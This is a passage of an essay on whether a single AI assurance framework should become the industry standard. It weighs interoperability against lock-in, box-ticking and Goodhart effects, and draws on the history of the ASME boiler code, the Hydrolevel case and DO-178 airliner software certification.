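# When One AI Assurance Framework Becomes the Industry Standard: Benefits, Lock-in, Box-Ticking and the Loss of Judgement

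## What an assurance framework is and how one becomes the standard

Assurance is the work of giving people good reason to trust something they cannot check for themselves. The word comes from accountancy, and people now use it in cyber security, quality management and artificial intelligence. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating the measurements, and communicating the result to those who need it. An assurance framework is a set method for gathering, judging and presenting evidence that a system meets stated goals such as safety.

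A standard is a published specification that many organisations follow, whether by choice, because a contract requires it, or because the law refers to it. Some industries have settled on one assurance framework as their standard, so nearly every firm proves its safety in the same way. The AI industry has no such standard, though many people want one.

### From a claim to the person who relies on it

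Suppose a city's housing agency uses software to rank applicants for rent support and claims it puts the neediest households first. An applicant or a councillor has no way to check that claim. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure an outsider could use to check such claims and tried it on two real systems: a public agency's tool for allocating housing help and a large company's tool for tagging business documents.

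The assessor (an auditor, certifier, evaluator or inspector) starts with a table of who is responsible for what at each stage of the system's life, from the decision to build it to monitoring after launch. She uses the table to identify whom to interview, and has a prepared set of questions for each of them, including the staff who use the system and the people it affects. She also collects the data, the model and the developers' test results. She grades all this evidence against a rubric that describes good practice at every stage, then writes up the result and her recommendations on a fixed template.

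To test the agency's claim, an assessor would ask how the agency defined need, whether anyone compared the rankings with what later happened to the households, and whether caseworkers follow the ranking or override it. A bad answer to any of these weakens the claim even if the software makes no calculation errors. The person relying on the report may be the agency's director, who must decide whether to keep the tool. She will not redo the interviews and may read only the summary, so she is trusting the assessor and the framework as much as the evidence.

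Kim and colleagues supported their design with those two pilots, which they ran themselves, and interviews with six outside experts. This is early evidence that assessors can use the framework to find real problems. They did not try to establish whether systems work better after going through it.

"Third-party" assurance has two common meanings, which differ on whether the company can pay the assessor. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), which draws on interviews with 15 people who work in or around AI assurance, calls assurance first-party when a company checks itself, second-party when it hires the checker, and third-party when the checker has no contract with the company. Kim and colleagues use "third-party" for anyone outside the team that builds and runs the system, which would include a paid consultant. A company that advertises a third-party assessment may mean either.

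The assessor's conclusion can take several forms. Certification is an assessor's statement that an organisation or product meets a standard. Attestation is an accountant's reported opinion on an organisation's claims about its own controls. Accreditation is a higher body's approval of the assessor as competent and impartial. There is little accreditation in AI assurance. The law firm Burges Salmon, summarising a government roadmap of September 2025, noted that the UK Accreditation Service did not accredit the existing certifications for AI assurance.

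### What a rule fixes and what it leaves open

Frameworks differ most in how much they leave to the organisation under assessment. A prescriptive rule specifies what to do. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire, requires an independent bias audit. The auditor must calculate the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. Two auditors with the same data should get the same number, but that number may measure the wrong thing, or only part of the right thing. A tool that picked applicants at random would score fairly well, and several of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed complained that the law ignores accuracy.

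A goal-based rule sets out what an organisation must achieve and leaves it to decide how to do so and how to prove it has. Under the UK's goal-based principles for AI, systems should work in a "robust, secure and safe way", and each sector's regulator decides what that means. Since no test is prescribed, the organisation has to argue that it has met the goal. The fullest form of such an argument is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Someone must then be able to tell whether the argument is good. For example, according to an independent report published by the UK government, rules cannot be relied on to determine whether a particular decision by an AI system is fair, so individual judgement is needed.

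Management-system rules apply to the organisation that makes a product, not to the product itself. They require a firm to have policies, assign responsibilities, assess its risks and review its own performance. The best-known example for AI is the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. A bank and a hospital can both follow such rules because they contain so little about banking or medicine, but for the same reason, following them is little evidence that any given system works.

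### How a framework becomes the norm

AI has many candidates besides the British guidance and ISO/IEC 42001. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, which many of Groves and colleagues' interviewees turn to although it is not formally a standard. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to go with the EU's AI Act. Software firms already show their customers SOC 2 reports, in which accountants attest to a firm's controls, and a newer standard called AIUC-1 covers AI agents. The leading developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which are their own policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them.

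Groves and colleagues found that their interviewees agreed more on the need for consensus standards than on any other subject. They disagreed about who should write them, and participants from several organisations each suggested that their own was best placed. This is partly because whoever writes the standard decides what counts as evidence, and everyone else then has to convert their methods to fit it.

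A framework can spread by imitation. A firm that does not know how to prove its system safe copies a respected competitor. This also gives it some protection, because after an accident a common method is easier to defend than a private one. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) observed that using an accepted technique "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence", whether or not the technique is efficient. Sociologists call the resulting likeness between organisations isomorphism. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of this research, warns that many empirical studies treated the likeness as the cause of the spread, when it is only a possible result. Firms can also come to look alike because the same customer or law put pressure on all of them.

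Large customers push suppliers to adopt a framework by writing it into their contracts. Once a supplier has done the work for one customer, it has every reason to offer the same report to the next. In June 2026, the trade association techUK reported in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that procurement teams were beginning to treat AI governance as a contractual obligation, and that most organisations buy their AI from someone else. Governments are very large buyers, and the UK has planned to build its AI Management Essentials, a free self-assessment questionnaire for companies, into public procurement, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace*.

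Insurers work in a similar way but have stronger incentives, because they pay when an assessment turns out wrong. They can refuse to cover a firm that hasn't adopted a particular framework, or charge it more. If few insurers serve a market, the method they prefer soon becomes the standard. Insurers need a record of past losses to set these terms sensibly, and the record for AI is short.

The law is the most forceful route. Legislators can write a method into the statute, as New York did, or refer to a standard maintained by someone else. The EU does the latter through a presumption of conformity, under which authorities presume that a product following a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A practice may predate the law that requires it by years. Groves and colleagues, quoted in Computer Weekly, recall that a Volvo engineer designed the three-point seat belt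 in 1959, Volvo waived its patent rights, other manufacturers followed, and British law began requiring car makers to fit belts in 1965. They also cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a case in which a company's internal assurance served to cover up what it was doing.

### The case for a single framework

If twenty suppliers sell AI tools to fifty buyers and every buyer insists on its own assessment method, the suppliers may face a thousand assessments between them. A framework that all fifty buyers accept would reduce that to twenty, one per supplier, and all the buyers could use each report. Small organisations gain most because, as Kim and colleagues point out, many lack the capacity to devise their own framework.

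A shared framework also helps the people who read assurance reports. An employer comparing two hiring tools learns little from two favourable reports if one assessor measured bias and the other measured uptime. If both assessors use the same criteria, the employer can see which tool did better, and a regulator can compare suppliers across the industry and identify any that lag behind.

A common framework also sets a minimum standard for the market. Without one, a careless supplier can invent an easy test, pass it and advertise the result, and buyers who cannot tell one test from another will favour whichever supplier spent least. Even a low minimum prevents some of this. Roughly for this reason, some of Groves and colleagues' interviewees spoke well of Local Law 144, which was incomplete but helped to make auditing normal.

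The largest long-run gain from a shared framework may be in learning from accidents. If firms describe their systems and failures in the same terms, an investigator who finds a fault at one firm can ask which check should have caught it and whether other firms relied on that check. One amendment to the framework then passes the lesson to all of them, whereas firms with their own private frameworks may never hear of it.

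Finally, assessors can't be examined and certified without an agreed standard. Kim and colleagues want AI to follow older industries, in which trained and independent professionals apply established standards. The British roadmap of 2025 proposed professional certification or registration for assessors, according to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that with a standard, auditors know "exactly what they're looking for", and the UK government says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". External criteria also strengthen an assessor's independence, because she can tell a paying client that she has no authority to waive a requirement.

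This is a strong case, but it is strongest when the thing being assessed doesn't change, and AI keeps changing. One practitioner told Groves and colleagues that the evaluation practices for AI agents, which act with some autonomy, are "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models. If that is even roughly right, an assessor trained on a syllabus written for chatbots would still have most of the subject to learn before assessing agents. The company Synoptix, in techUK's *Why AI assurance will continue to fail*, goes further and doubts that any predefined set of controls can cover the particular risks of each model, dataset and use. It favours tailored arguments of the kind used in aerospace and defence. Still, the main worry about an early standard is that nobody will be able to leave it, more than that it will be imperfect.

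### Lock-in

Lock-in occurs when people keep using a method because others already use it, even where a better one exists. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives the standard example, the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine to stop the typebars from jamming, and Remington's mechanics finished the layout in 1873. By the start of the 1880s there were perhaps 5,000 such machines in the United States, and rival designs were appearing that did not jam and so did not need the layout. But when touch typing arrived, its teachers adapted it to the Remington keyboard from the beginning. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. By the mid-1890s QWERTY was the standard.

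David named three conditions behind this outcome. The machine had to match the typist's skills, each user's costs fell as more people adopted the system, and the investment was hard to reverse because typists could not easily change their habits, even though manufacturers could change the keys cheaply. All three have close parallels in assurance. Assessors' training, buyers' contract terms and firms' archives of evidence have to match. A report is worth more when more customers accept it. A firm that has spent two years arranging its records around one framework will be reluctant to start again.

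The economist Brian Arthur supplied the general model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). He asks the reader to imagine an island where cars arrive and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they use both. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everybody joins it, and a small inducement to switch will then move no one. In the model, some adopters naturally prefer technology A and others B, they arrive in random order, and each technology becomes more valuable as more people choose it. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives an example in which each type of adopter favours its own technology by 2 points, and every ten earlier adoptions of a technology add 1 point to its value. Once one technology leads by more than 20 adoptions, even adopters who naturally prefer the other choose it, so its lead can only grow. An observer who knows all these values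 can predict that one technology will take the whole market, but not which one.

The same reasoning applies to two assurance frameworks. Suppose a newcomer's payoff is the framework's fit, meaning how well it suits the systems under assessment, plus 0.5 for each existing user. Framework A came out first and has a fit of 10. Framework B has a fit of 14, so it is better for everyone when both have the same number of users.

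| Earlier users, all on A | Newcomer's payoff on A | Newcomer's payoff on B | Payoff on B had they all chosen B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| 8 | 14 | 14 | 18 |
| 9 | 14.5 | 14 | 18.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 14 | 24 |
| 40 | 30 | 14 | 34 |

With eight users on A and none on B, a newcomer is indifferent. Once A has more than eight, each newcomer picks A, which is the right choice given what the others have done. Yet forty users would get 34 each if they were all on B, and they get only 30 each on A. They can't easily switch, because no one wants to move early. If 17 of the forty moved to B together, B would become the better choice for anyone who came after (22.5 against 21.5), but the 17 would be worse off than before they moved, and would be better off only once 33 of the forty had switched.

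The outcome in this example depends on B arriving late. If both frameworks had been available from the start, the first user would have chosen B, and so would everyone after. Arthur thought the most common real case was a technology that people adopted when it suited conditions, before those conditions changed. An assurance method from the early years of a fast-moving technology fits that description uncomfortably well.

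Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have argued for decades that harmful lock-in is much rarer than such models suggest, starting with the case of the QWERTY keyboard. David had relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, according to which the cost of retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout would be recovered within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis reviewed the typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior. Puffert sides with David on the theory but accepts that the experiments were dubious, and reports that the ergonomic studies Liebowitz and Margolis cited put Dvorak's advantage at two to six per cent at most. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, concluded that QWERTY and its foreign variants were efficient answers to the problems of their own settings.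 QWERTY is therefore a poor example of a market stuck with the wrong standard, although it is the most famous one. David's account of how QWERTY won, through the typing schools, holds up better, and Puffert says the critics never addressed it.

Liebowitz and Margolis also object on theoretical grounds. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* separates cases in which an early choice does no harm, cases in which it proves regrettable but nobody could have known, and cases in which somebody knew of a better, feasible path and people still did not take it. They argue that only the last is a real market failure, and that it needs "very restrictive conditions" because anyone who knows that B is better can profit from knowing it. In the example above, when A has nine users, B's owner could win the next newcomer by paying just over 0.5. When A has forty, the owner would have to pay 32 newcomers in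 a row, about 264 in all, before others would choose B without being paid, which would still be a good investment in a big enough market.

The argument works best for products with owners. A framework without an owner has nobody to subsidise it, which is the situation Arthur's model assumes. Puffert replies to the critics that foresight is typically poor and that a market can lock in before the payoffs are known. AI assurance seems to be in this position, because there is still little evidence on whether firms that pass any given framework run safer systems. Liebowitz and Margolis would class a bad outcome here as regrettable but not as a market failure. The distinction might be little comfort to a regulator stuck with the framework, but it does affect the remedy, since better evidence early on would do more good than a subsidy later.

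The dispute was never fully settled. David, in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, argued that the critics had misunderstood the theory's implications for policy. Liebowitz and Margolis (2013), in *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement*, complained that the theory's defenders now wanted it to do without empirical support. Arthur himself accepted that two technologies can share the market if the benefits of additional users stop growing at some point. A framework that fifty customers accept may be worth nearly as much as one that five hundred accept, which would leave room for a rival.

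### Paper and practice

Even when no better rival exists, a framework can fail through box-ticking, where firms produce what it asks for without doing the thinking its designers wanted to prompt. Groves and colleagues' interviewees described standards that work as binary checklists, on which the assessor can record that an impact assessment exists but not whether it is any good. A firm can comply honestly with such a list and learn nothing about its system. Some interviewees would accept this for a while in order to get started. Others feared that even a short period of symbolic compliance would discredit the profession.

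Decoupling is a gap between the practices an organisation documents and those it carries out. It differs from box-ticking, in which a firm may do everything its paperwork describes. Meyer and Rowan explained why this gap can be stable. Organisations adopt structures that others regard as proper because these bring legitimacy and resources, whether or not they help with the work, and often they hinder it. An organisation that needs both the legitimacy and the output therefore keeps the two apart, "building gaps between their formal structures and actual work activities", and avoids close inspection, which would expose the gap. On this account, decoupling can arise without bad faith when outsiders value a framework that insiders find awkward.

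The accounting scholar Michael Power (1999) argued in *The Audit Society* that audits impose values on the organisations that undergo them, often with unintended harmful effects. According to an account of his research by the LSE, where he teaches, organisations introduced quantitative performance measures to make themselves auditable, and the measures then shaped how they worked. The book was influential but had gaps. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) takes up three that critics had raised. The book dwelt on Britain, it tended to pick cases in which the effect was already present, and it had no theory of why auditing persists when so many people deplore it. The second gap makes it hard to judge from the book how common the effect is. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* tries to explain the persistence of auditing through the audit trail, arguing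 that the everyday habit of leaving records for a later checker shapes the outlook of the people who keep them.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Suppose that AI developers with thick files of test results tend to have safer systems, because careful developers both test a great deal and fix what they find. If buyers start demanding thick files, careless developers can produce them too, without lying, by running many easy tests. Thickness then no longer distinguishes careful developers from careless ones. The more buyers adopt the same measure, the more developers gain by aiming at it, so wide adoption itself makes a standard framework less informative.

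Uniformity has another drawback, even if every firm and assessor is diligent. In a method monoculture, all parties use the same method and so miss the flaws that method misses. If two assessors use unrelated methods and each misses one flaw in ten, about one flaw in a hundred gets past both. If they use the same method and the method is the reason for the misses, both miss the same flaws, and the rate stays at one in ten however many assessors the buyer hires.

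## Steam boilers: one code, inspected by insurers

Steam boilers are the strongest historical case for a single standard. In the 1880s a boiler exploded in the United States about every other day. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, from March 1881, reported 170 explosions in the previous year, which killed 259 people and injured 555. The figures came from the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, the first American firm to insure boilers. *Steam*, a boiler maker's handbook, lists 198 explosions for 1887 and adds that many others doubtless went unrecorded. The country had about 100,000 boilers by 1890, so roughly one in 500 exploded each year.

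The rules that existed were mostly local. Philadelphia had an early boiler law, Massachusetts improved on it, and Ohio and several cities then copied Massachusetts, according to *The Causes of Boiler Explosions*, an article of the period. Boiler makers themselves wanted uniform rules. In 1903 a committee of their trade association pressed the federal steamboat inspectors to revise their boiler rules completely, according to Meier's *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service*. Meier was president of a boiler company, and he proposed the national code in 1911.

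### The Brockton explosion

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. It brought down a wing of the building, and the ruins caught fire. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), published in Hartford's own journal, The Locomotive, counted 58 dead and 117 injured. Hartford had insured the boiler, and its inspector had examined the inside on 28 December 1904 and pronounced it perfectly safe. The factory apparently did not fire the boiler again until the day before the explosion.

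The boiler's shell was a cylinder of curved steel plates whose edges overlapped and were joined by two rows of rivets in what is called a lap joint. A crack can start on the hidden faces where two plates touch and grow outwards through the metal. Until it breaks through, nobody can see it from either side and the boiler does not leak. The Locomotive had an obvious interest in concluding that Hartford's inspector could not have found the crack, but five boiler experts, two of them state inspectors and three employed by insurers, said much the same at the inquest. The danger was already known. In 1897 American Machinist, reporting an explosion that killed a Hartford inspector, reprinted a warning about cracked plates that The Locomotive had already published twice.

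The district attorney found nobody criminally responsible and laid the moral blame on whoever had invented the lap-joint boiler. Thousands of other factories used the same design, so this factory's choice was easy to defend. Britain had faced a similar difficulty. *State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* argues that the common law failed to adapt to technological change, and that this failure encouraged regulation.

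After a second shoe-factory explosion, at Lynn in 1906, Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907. A five-man board published the detailed rules in 1908, according to *140 Years and Counting*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). In 1911 ASME formed a committee, chaired by a former member of the Massachusetts board, to write a code that every state could use. The first edition, dated 1914 and published in 1915, was a single book of 114 small pages. By 1982, 46 states and all but one of the Canadian provinces had adopted the code, as Justice Blackmun noted in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), a Supreme Court case described below. South Carolina was among the last states to act, and *South Carolina's New Boiler Law* (Brennan, 2005) explains why it had only just done so.

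### How the system works

The central calculation sets the highest pressure at which a boiler may run. Steam tries to split the shell lengthwise. For each inch of the shell's length, a pressure P pushes the two halves apart with a force of P × 2R, where R is the inside radius. The two walls resist with a strength of 2 × TS × t, where t is their thickness and TS is the steel's tensile strength, the pull per square inch at which it breaks. Rivet holes make the seam weaker than the plate, so engineers multiply by the joint's efficiency E, which is the seam's strength as a fraction of the solid plate's. They then divide by a safety factor FS. The formula in Iowa Administrative Code's *Maximum allowable working pressure for steel boilers* (2012), which covers older boilers, is

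maximum pressure = (TS × t × E) ÷ (R × FS)

The Brockton boiler was 72 inches across, with plates three-eighths of an inch thick. Suppose its steel had a strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch, the figure Iowa prescribes when the actual strength is unknown. Suppose also that the joint's efficiency was 0.70, a plausible value for two rows of rivets. The bursting pressure is then 55,000 × 0.375 × 0.70 ÷ 36, or about 401 pounds per square inch. With a safety factor of 4, Iowa's minimum, the boiler could run at 100 pounds.

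The factor allows for whatever the calculation leaves out, such as corrosion, bad rivets or a gauge that reads low. By the same arithmetic, a boiler running at 100 pounds would hold until a crack had destroyed three-quarters of the seam's strength. A factor of 8 would halve the permitted pressure, and the boiler would then hold until the seam had lost seven-eighths of its strength. Iowa requires that higher factor for one class of boiler with long lap seams. A large factor therefore lets a boiler hold for longer as a crack grows, but it does not reveal the crack. The Brockton boiler passed a water-pressure test at 150 pounds when new, but that test did not reveal its crack either, since the crack grew later.

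The formula also depends on accurate values, so the code specifies the steel. California's Industrial Accident Commission reprinted the 1914 edition in its *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916), a draft for public comment. The steelmaker had to test three strips from every plate. He stretched one until it broke, bent another double while cold, and bent the third after heating it cherry red and quenching it in water. The bent strips must not crack on the outside. He then stamped each shell plate in three places with his name, the batch, the grade and the minimum strength, so that an inspector could still read the value of TS on the finished boiler.

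Under the California draft, most boilers would undergo an internal and external inspection every year. An inspector who had passed a state examination would certify the permitted pressure, and the owner would display the certificate under glass in the boiler room. Existing boilers could stay in service if an inspection found them safe. Unconventional designs would remain legal, but a new boiler without ASME's stamp would need a joint inspection by the Commission and a second qualified inspector. It would also need a safety factor of at least 6, which would lower the permitted pressure of the boiler in the example to 67 pounds.

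The committee that wrote the code expected it to need revision, so it asked ASME for a permanent committee to modify the rules "as the state of the art advances". This committee would meet at least every two years and hear from all interested parties. Manufacturers and inspectors also ask what particular rules mean, and the answers, called interpretations, become guidance for others. ASME reports that the code has grown from 114 pages to 28 books. The first edition was cautious, though. Its drafters told ASME that they had avoided "undue hardship" by not departing too widely from existing practice, so the code largely required all manufacturers to do what good ones already did.

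### The insurers' stake

California proposed to leave much of the inspecting to insurance companies. It would exempt an insured boiler from state inspection if the insurer's inspectors passed the state's examination and sent in a copy of every annual report within 21 days. Insurers would also have to report any boiler they refused to cover, and why.

An insurer pays for its inspectors' mistakes, whereas an inspector who lives on fees from owners may lose a customer by being strict. Insurance-backed standards for AI agents rest on the same idea. *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper Fitch wrote for actuaries in about 1916, reports that boiler insurers spent about half of their premiums on inspection. Fitch warned that an insurer who tried to save on inspection risked a disproportionate rise in losses. He reproduced a table from *The Locomotive* showing that inspectors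 found 178,992 defects in 1915 and classed 22,077 of them as dangerous. The industry compiled these numbers itself, and nobody can say how many of the defects would have led to an explosion, but they included serious ones such as 1,489 overloaded safety valves and 3,371 fractured plates and heads.

An insurer's incentive to prevent an explosion is limited by what the policy would pay. Until shortly before Fitch wrote, companies thought about $5,000 of cover per boiler a proper average, while the Brockton disaster destroyed some $250,000 of property and killed 58 people. An insurer with so little at stake on each boiler had limited reason to insist on an expensive redesign, and one that refused every lap-joint boiler would presumably have lost customers to its rivals. Hartford had been in business for 39 years when the Brockton boiler exploded, and had warned about hidden cracks, yet it went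 on insuring boilers that could develop them. A code can solve this problem because it binds all manufacturers at once. The insurers' own incentive was also growing. By 1916, policies of several hundred thousand dollars, covering deaths and injuries as well as property, were no longer unusual, partly because of new liability and compensation laws.

### How much of the improvement was due to the code

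The decline in explosions after 1915 is less well documented than their frequency before it. ASME credits the code with having "contributed significantly to public safety", which is surely right but not quantified. An estimate of the code's contribution to the decline would have to allow for several other changes that happened at about the same time.

Steel was improving anyway, so some better steel would have reached boilers without the ASME code. The code's specification for boiler plate resembled one that the American Society for Testing Materials already had, and the steelmakers' association had approved it. The code's contribution was to bring better steel to the cheapest boilers too.

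Inspection had also achieved a good deal without a common code. An association in Manchester began inspecting boilers in 1855, and an English company added insurance in 1859. Fitch reports that boiler casualties were lower in England than in the United States, using statistics from decades before ASME had a boiler code. He attributed the difference to American "hustle" and rapid industrial growth, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inspection.

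The move to other sources of power can explain little of any early improvement, since Fitch wrote that electricity had not yet seriously affected boiler insurance. The move must have mattered later, because a factory that runs its machines on bought electricity needs no steam engine. Owners were also replacing two or three small boilers with one large one, which left fewer boilers that could explode.

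Railway locomotives are closer to a test of whether compulsory rules can work without insurers. Most had no insurance, and their accident record was very poor. Federal regulators then required approval of their design, construction and inspection, and Fitch saw a noticeable decrease in explosions in the next year or two. This suggests that such rules can work without insurers, although the period was short and the regulators changed design and inspection together. Steamboats are a reason for caution. Federal regulation cut their explosions sharply at first, but steamboat travel had been getting safer from the beginning, and government research on boilers may have helped more than the rules did.

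Rules of this kind did not stop every explosion, even where they applied. In December 1910 a boiler exploded at an ice company in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, killing 17 people. A state inspector had approved it that year for 70 pounds of pressure, but its pressure gauge was faulty.

The strongest claim for the code is therefore narrow. Rule-makers could restrict a dangerous design that inspectors could not reliably catch. California's draft did this by capping the pressure of lap-joint boilers and requiring a higher safety factor when nobody knew their age. The code also deserves some credit for the rest of the improvement, probably a large share, but we cannot tell how much from these figures.

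Boilers were also unusually well suited to a standard. Engineers knew that a boiler explodes when a part is too weak for the pressure, and they could calculate that pressure in advance. Bending a strip of steel to test it is cheap and gives much the same result in any factory. When a rule was inadequate, the failure was public and violent, and the wreckage usually contained evidence of the cause, which the committee could use at its next revision. Without such failures, the committee would have had little to correct at its regular meetings. An AI standard would start with far fewer of these advantages, since nobody can yet calculate the point at which a model will fail, as engineers can for a steel shell.

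### The Hydrolevel case

The same code gave a manufacturer a way to hurt a competitor. McDonnell & Miller had long dominated the market for low-water fuel cutoffs, which stop the fuel when a boiler's water runs low. Its device used a float. In the mid-1960s a small company, Hydrolevel, began selling one with a fixed probe. Boiling water surges and bubbles, which could briefly uncover the probe even when there was plenty of water, so Hydrolevel added a time delay to prevent needless shutdowns. In early 1971 it won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer.

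John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay was acceptable. ASME's staff referred the letter to Hardin, who replied that a delay gave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay at a safe level. The appeals court later pointed out that this did not follow, because a cutoff placed high enough can wait a little and still act in time. An ASME official signed the reply without checking it, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

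After Hydrolevel complained, the full committee agreed in 1972 that the code did not prohibit time delays, but customers stayed wary. An internal ASME investigation cleared everyone involved, and James's part in the letter became known only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, but before the trial it had sold everything, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

Hardin worked for the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler, whose controlling company bought McDonnell & Miller within the year. Even without that connection, an insurer's incentives would have offered little protection here, because insurers pay when a boiler explodes but not when a good new device fails to reach the market.

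In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law because Hardin had acted with its apparent authority. Blackmun described how a single "unofficial" letter had seriously injured a competitor. He also cited a 1973 memo in which a McDonnell & Miller executive praised James's skill in getting code bodies to "legislate" for the firm's products. The executive called this a planned strategy and said it had helped win a market share above 70 per cent. The writer wanted the company to keep James and may have exaggerated, but the memo suggests that the letter was more than one man's lapse.

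Justice Powell, dissenting, noted that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code and that the case concerned one fraudulent answer. He feared that the society might protect itself by no longer answering inquiries. The trial court had awarded more than $7 million against ASME, whereas McDonnell & Miller had settled for $725,000 and Hartford for $75,000. ASME eventually settled for $4.75 million after a retrial on damages. One documented abuse among so many inquiries suggests that the code was seldom used against competitors, but court records don't show the designs that firms abandon because they expect a refusal.

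People with a commercial interest are often the ones who understand the equipment, so ASME could not simply exclude them. *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011), from the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), defends their participation if the committee balances the interests and everyone discloses their own. After the Hydrolevel affair, ASME began publishing all written technical inquiries about its codes, with its answers. The review that accompanied publication revealed technical errors in a few answers, and ASME printed the corrections beside the original replies.

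## Airliner software and the Boeing 737 MAX

Software fails when its instructions are wrong for the circumstances, rather than by corroding or wearing out as a steam boiler does. No set of tests can cover everything that might happen in flight, so the aviation industry judges airliner software largely by how carefully its makers specified, wrote and checked it. The standard for this work is DO-178, published by the American body RTCA and, as ED-12, by its European counterpart, EUROCAE.

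Regulators allow other ways to gain approval, but nearly everyone uses DO-178. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) called it the de facto standard worldwide for civilian aircraft. DO-178 has an outstanding safety record. Yet the Boeing 737 MAX came through the same approval system, and two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Both can be true because DO-178 covers only part of what makes software safe.

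### From severity to objectives

Safety engineers begin with the whole aircraft. For each function, such as steering or pumping fuel, they work out what would happen if it stopped, went wrong or acted when it shouldn't, and grade the worst outcome. The grade determines how often regulators will tolerate the failure and which of five levels the software belongs to. Each level has its own list of objectives. *Making the Implicit Explicit*, by the NASA engineer C. Michael Holloway, counts the objectives in DO-178C, the current version of the standard.

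| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft may be lost | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: the crew may be unable to cope | 1 in 10,000,000 | 69 |
| C | Major: less margin for error, more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 63 |
| D | Minor | More often than that | 26 |
| E | None | No limit | 0 |

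In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, the computer scientist John Rushby (2011) gives a derivation of the figure for level A. Suppose 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 possible catastrophic failures. Each must occur no more than once in a billion hours if the fleet is to suffer only about one catastrophic failure in its lifetime. Manufacturers now build some types in the thousands and airlines fly them for longer, but regulators have kept the figure.

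Nobody can test a program for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. The objectives in DO-178 therefore concern correctness, meaning that the software does what its requirements specify, and developers must produce more evidence at the higher levels. Holloway judged that 21 of the 71 objectives for level A bear directly on whether the software is correct. Another 36 affect how confident anyone should be in its correctness, for example by requiring a system for reporting problems, and the other 14 provide context.

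Much of the work is tracing. For example, the fuel system might be required to keep the two wing tanks within 500 kilograms of each other. Engineers turn that requirement into requirements for the program, then into more detailed ones for each calculation, and finally into code, recording the links at every step. A checker can follow the links down to see which lines of code fulfil the requirement and which tests run them, or up from any line of code to the requirement that justifies it. A line without such a requirement has no recorded reason to be there and might do something unexpected in flight.

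At the higher levels, someone outside the development team must do part of the checking, though that person may work for the same company. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, lists 33 objectives that need this independence at level A, 21 at level B and 8 at level C.

### Four tests for one decision

The levels also differ in how thoroughly developers must test. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program at least once. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

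Suppose a program raises the spoilers, the wing panels that help an aircraft slow down after landing. It should raise them if the pilot has armed them (A) and either the wheels are spinning (B) or the landing gear is carrying the aircraft's weight (C). The decision is "A and (B or C)". The three conditions can combine in eight ways, but four tests are enough for MC/DC.

| Test | A: armed | B: wheels spinning | C: weight on gear | Raise the spoilers? |
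|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different results, so A affects the decision. Tests 1 and 3 show in the same way that B does, and tests 3 and 4 show that C does. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, according to the testing-tool company LDRA, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that means 11 tests instead of 1,024.

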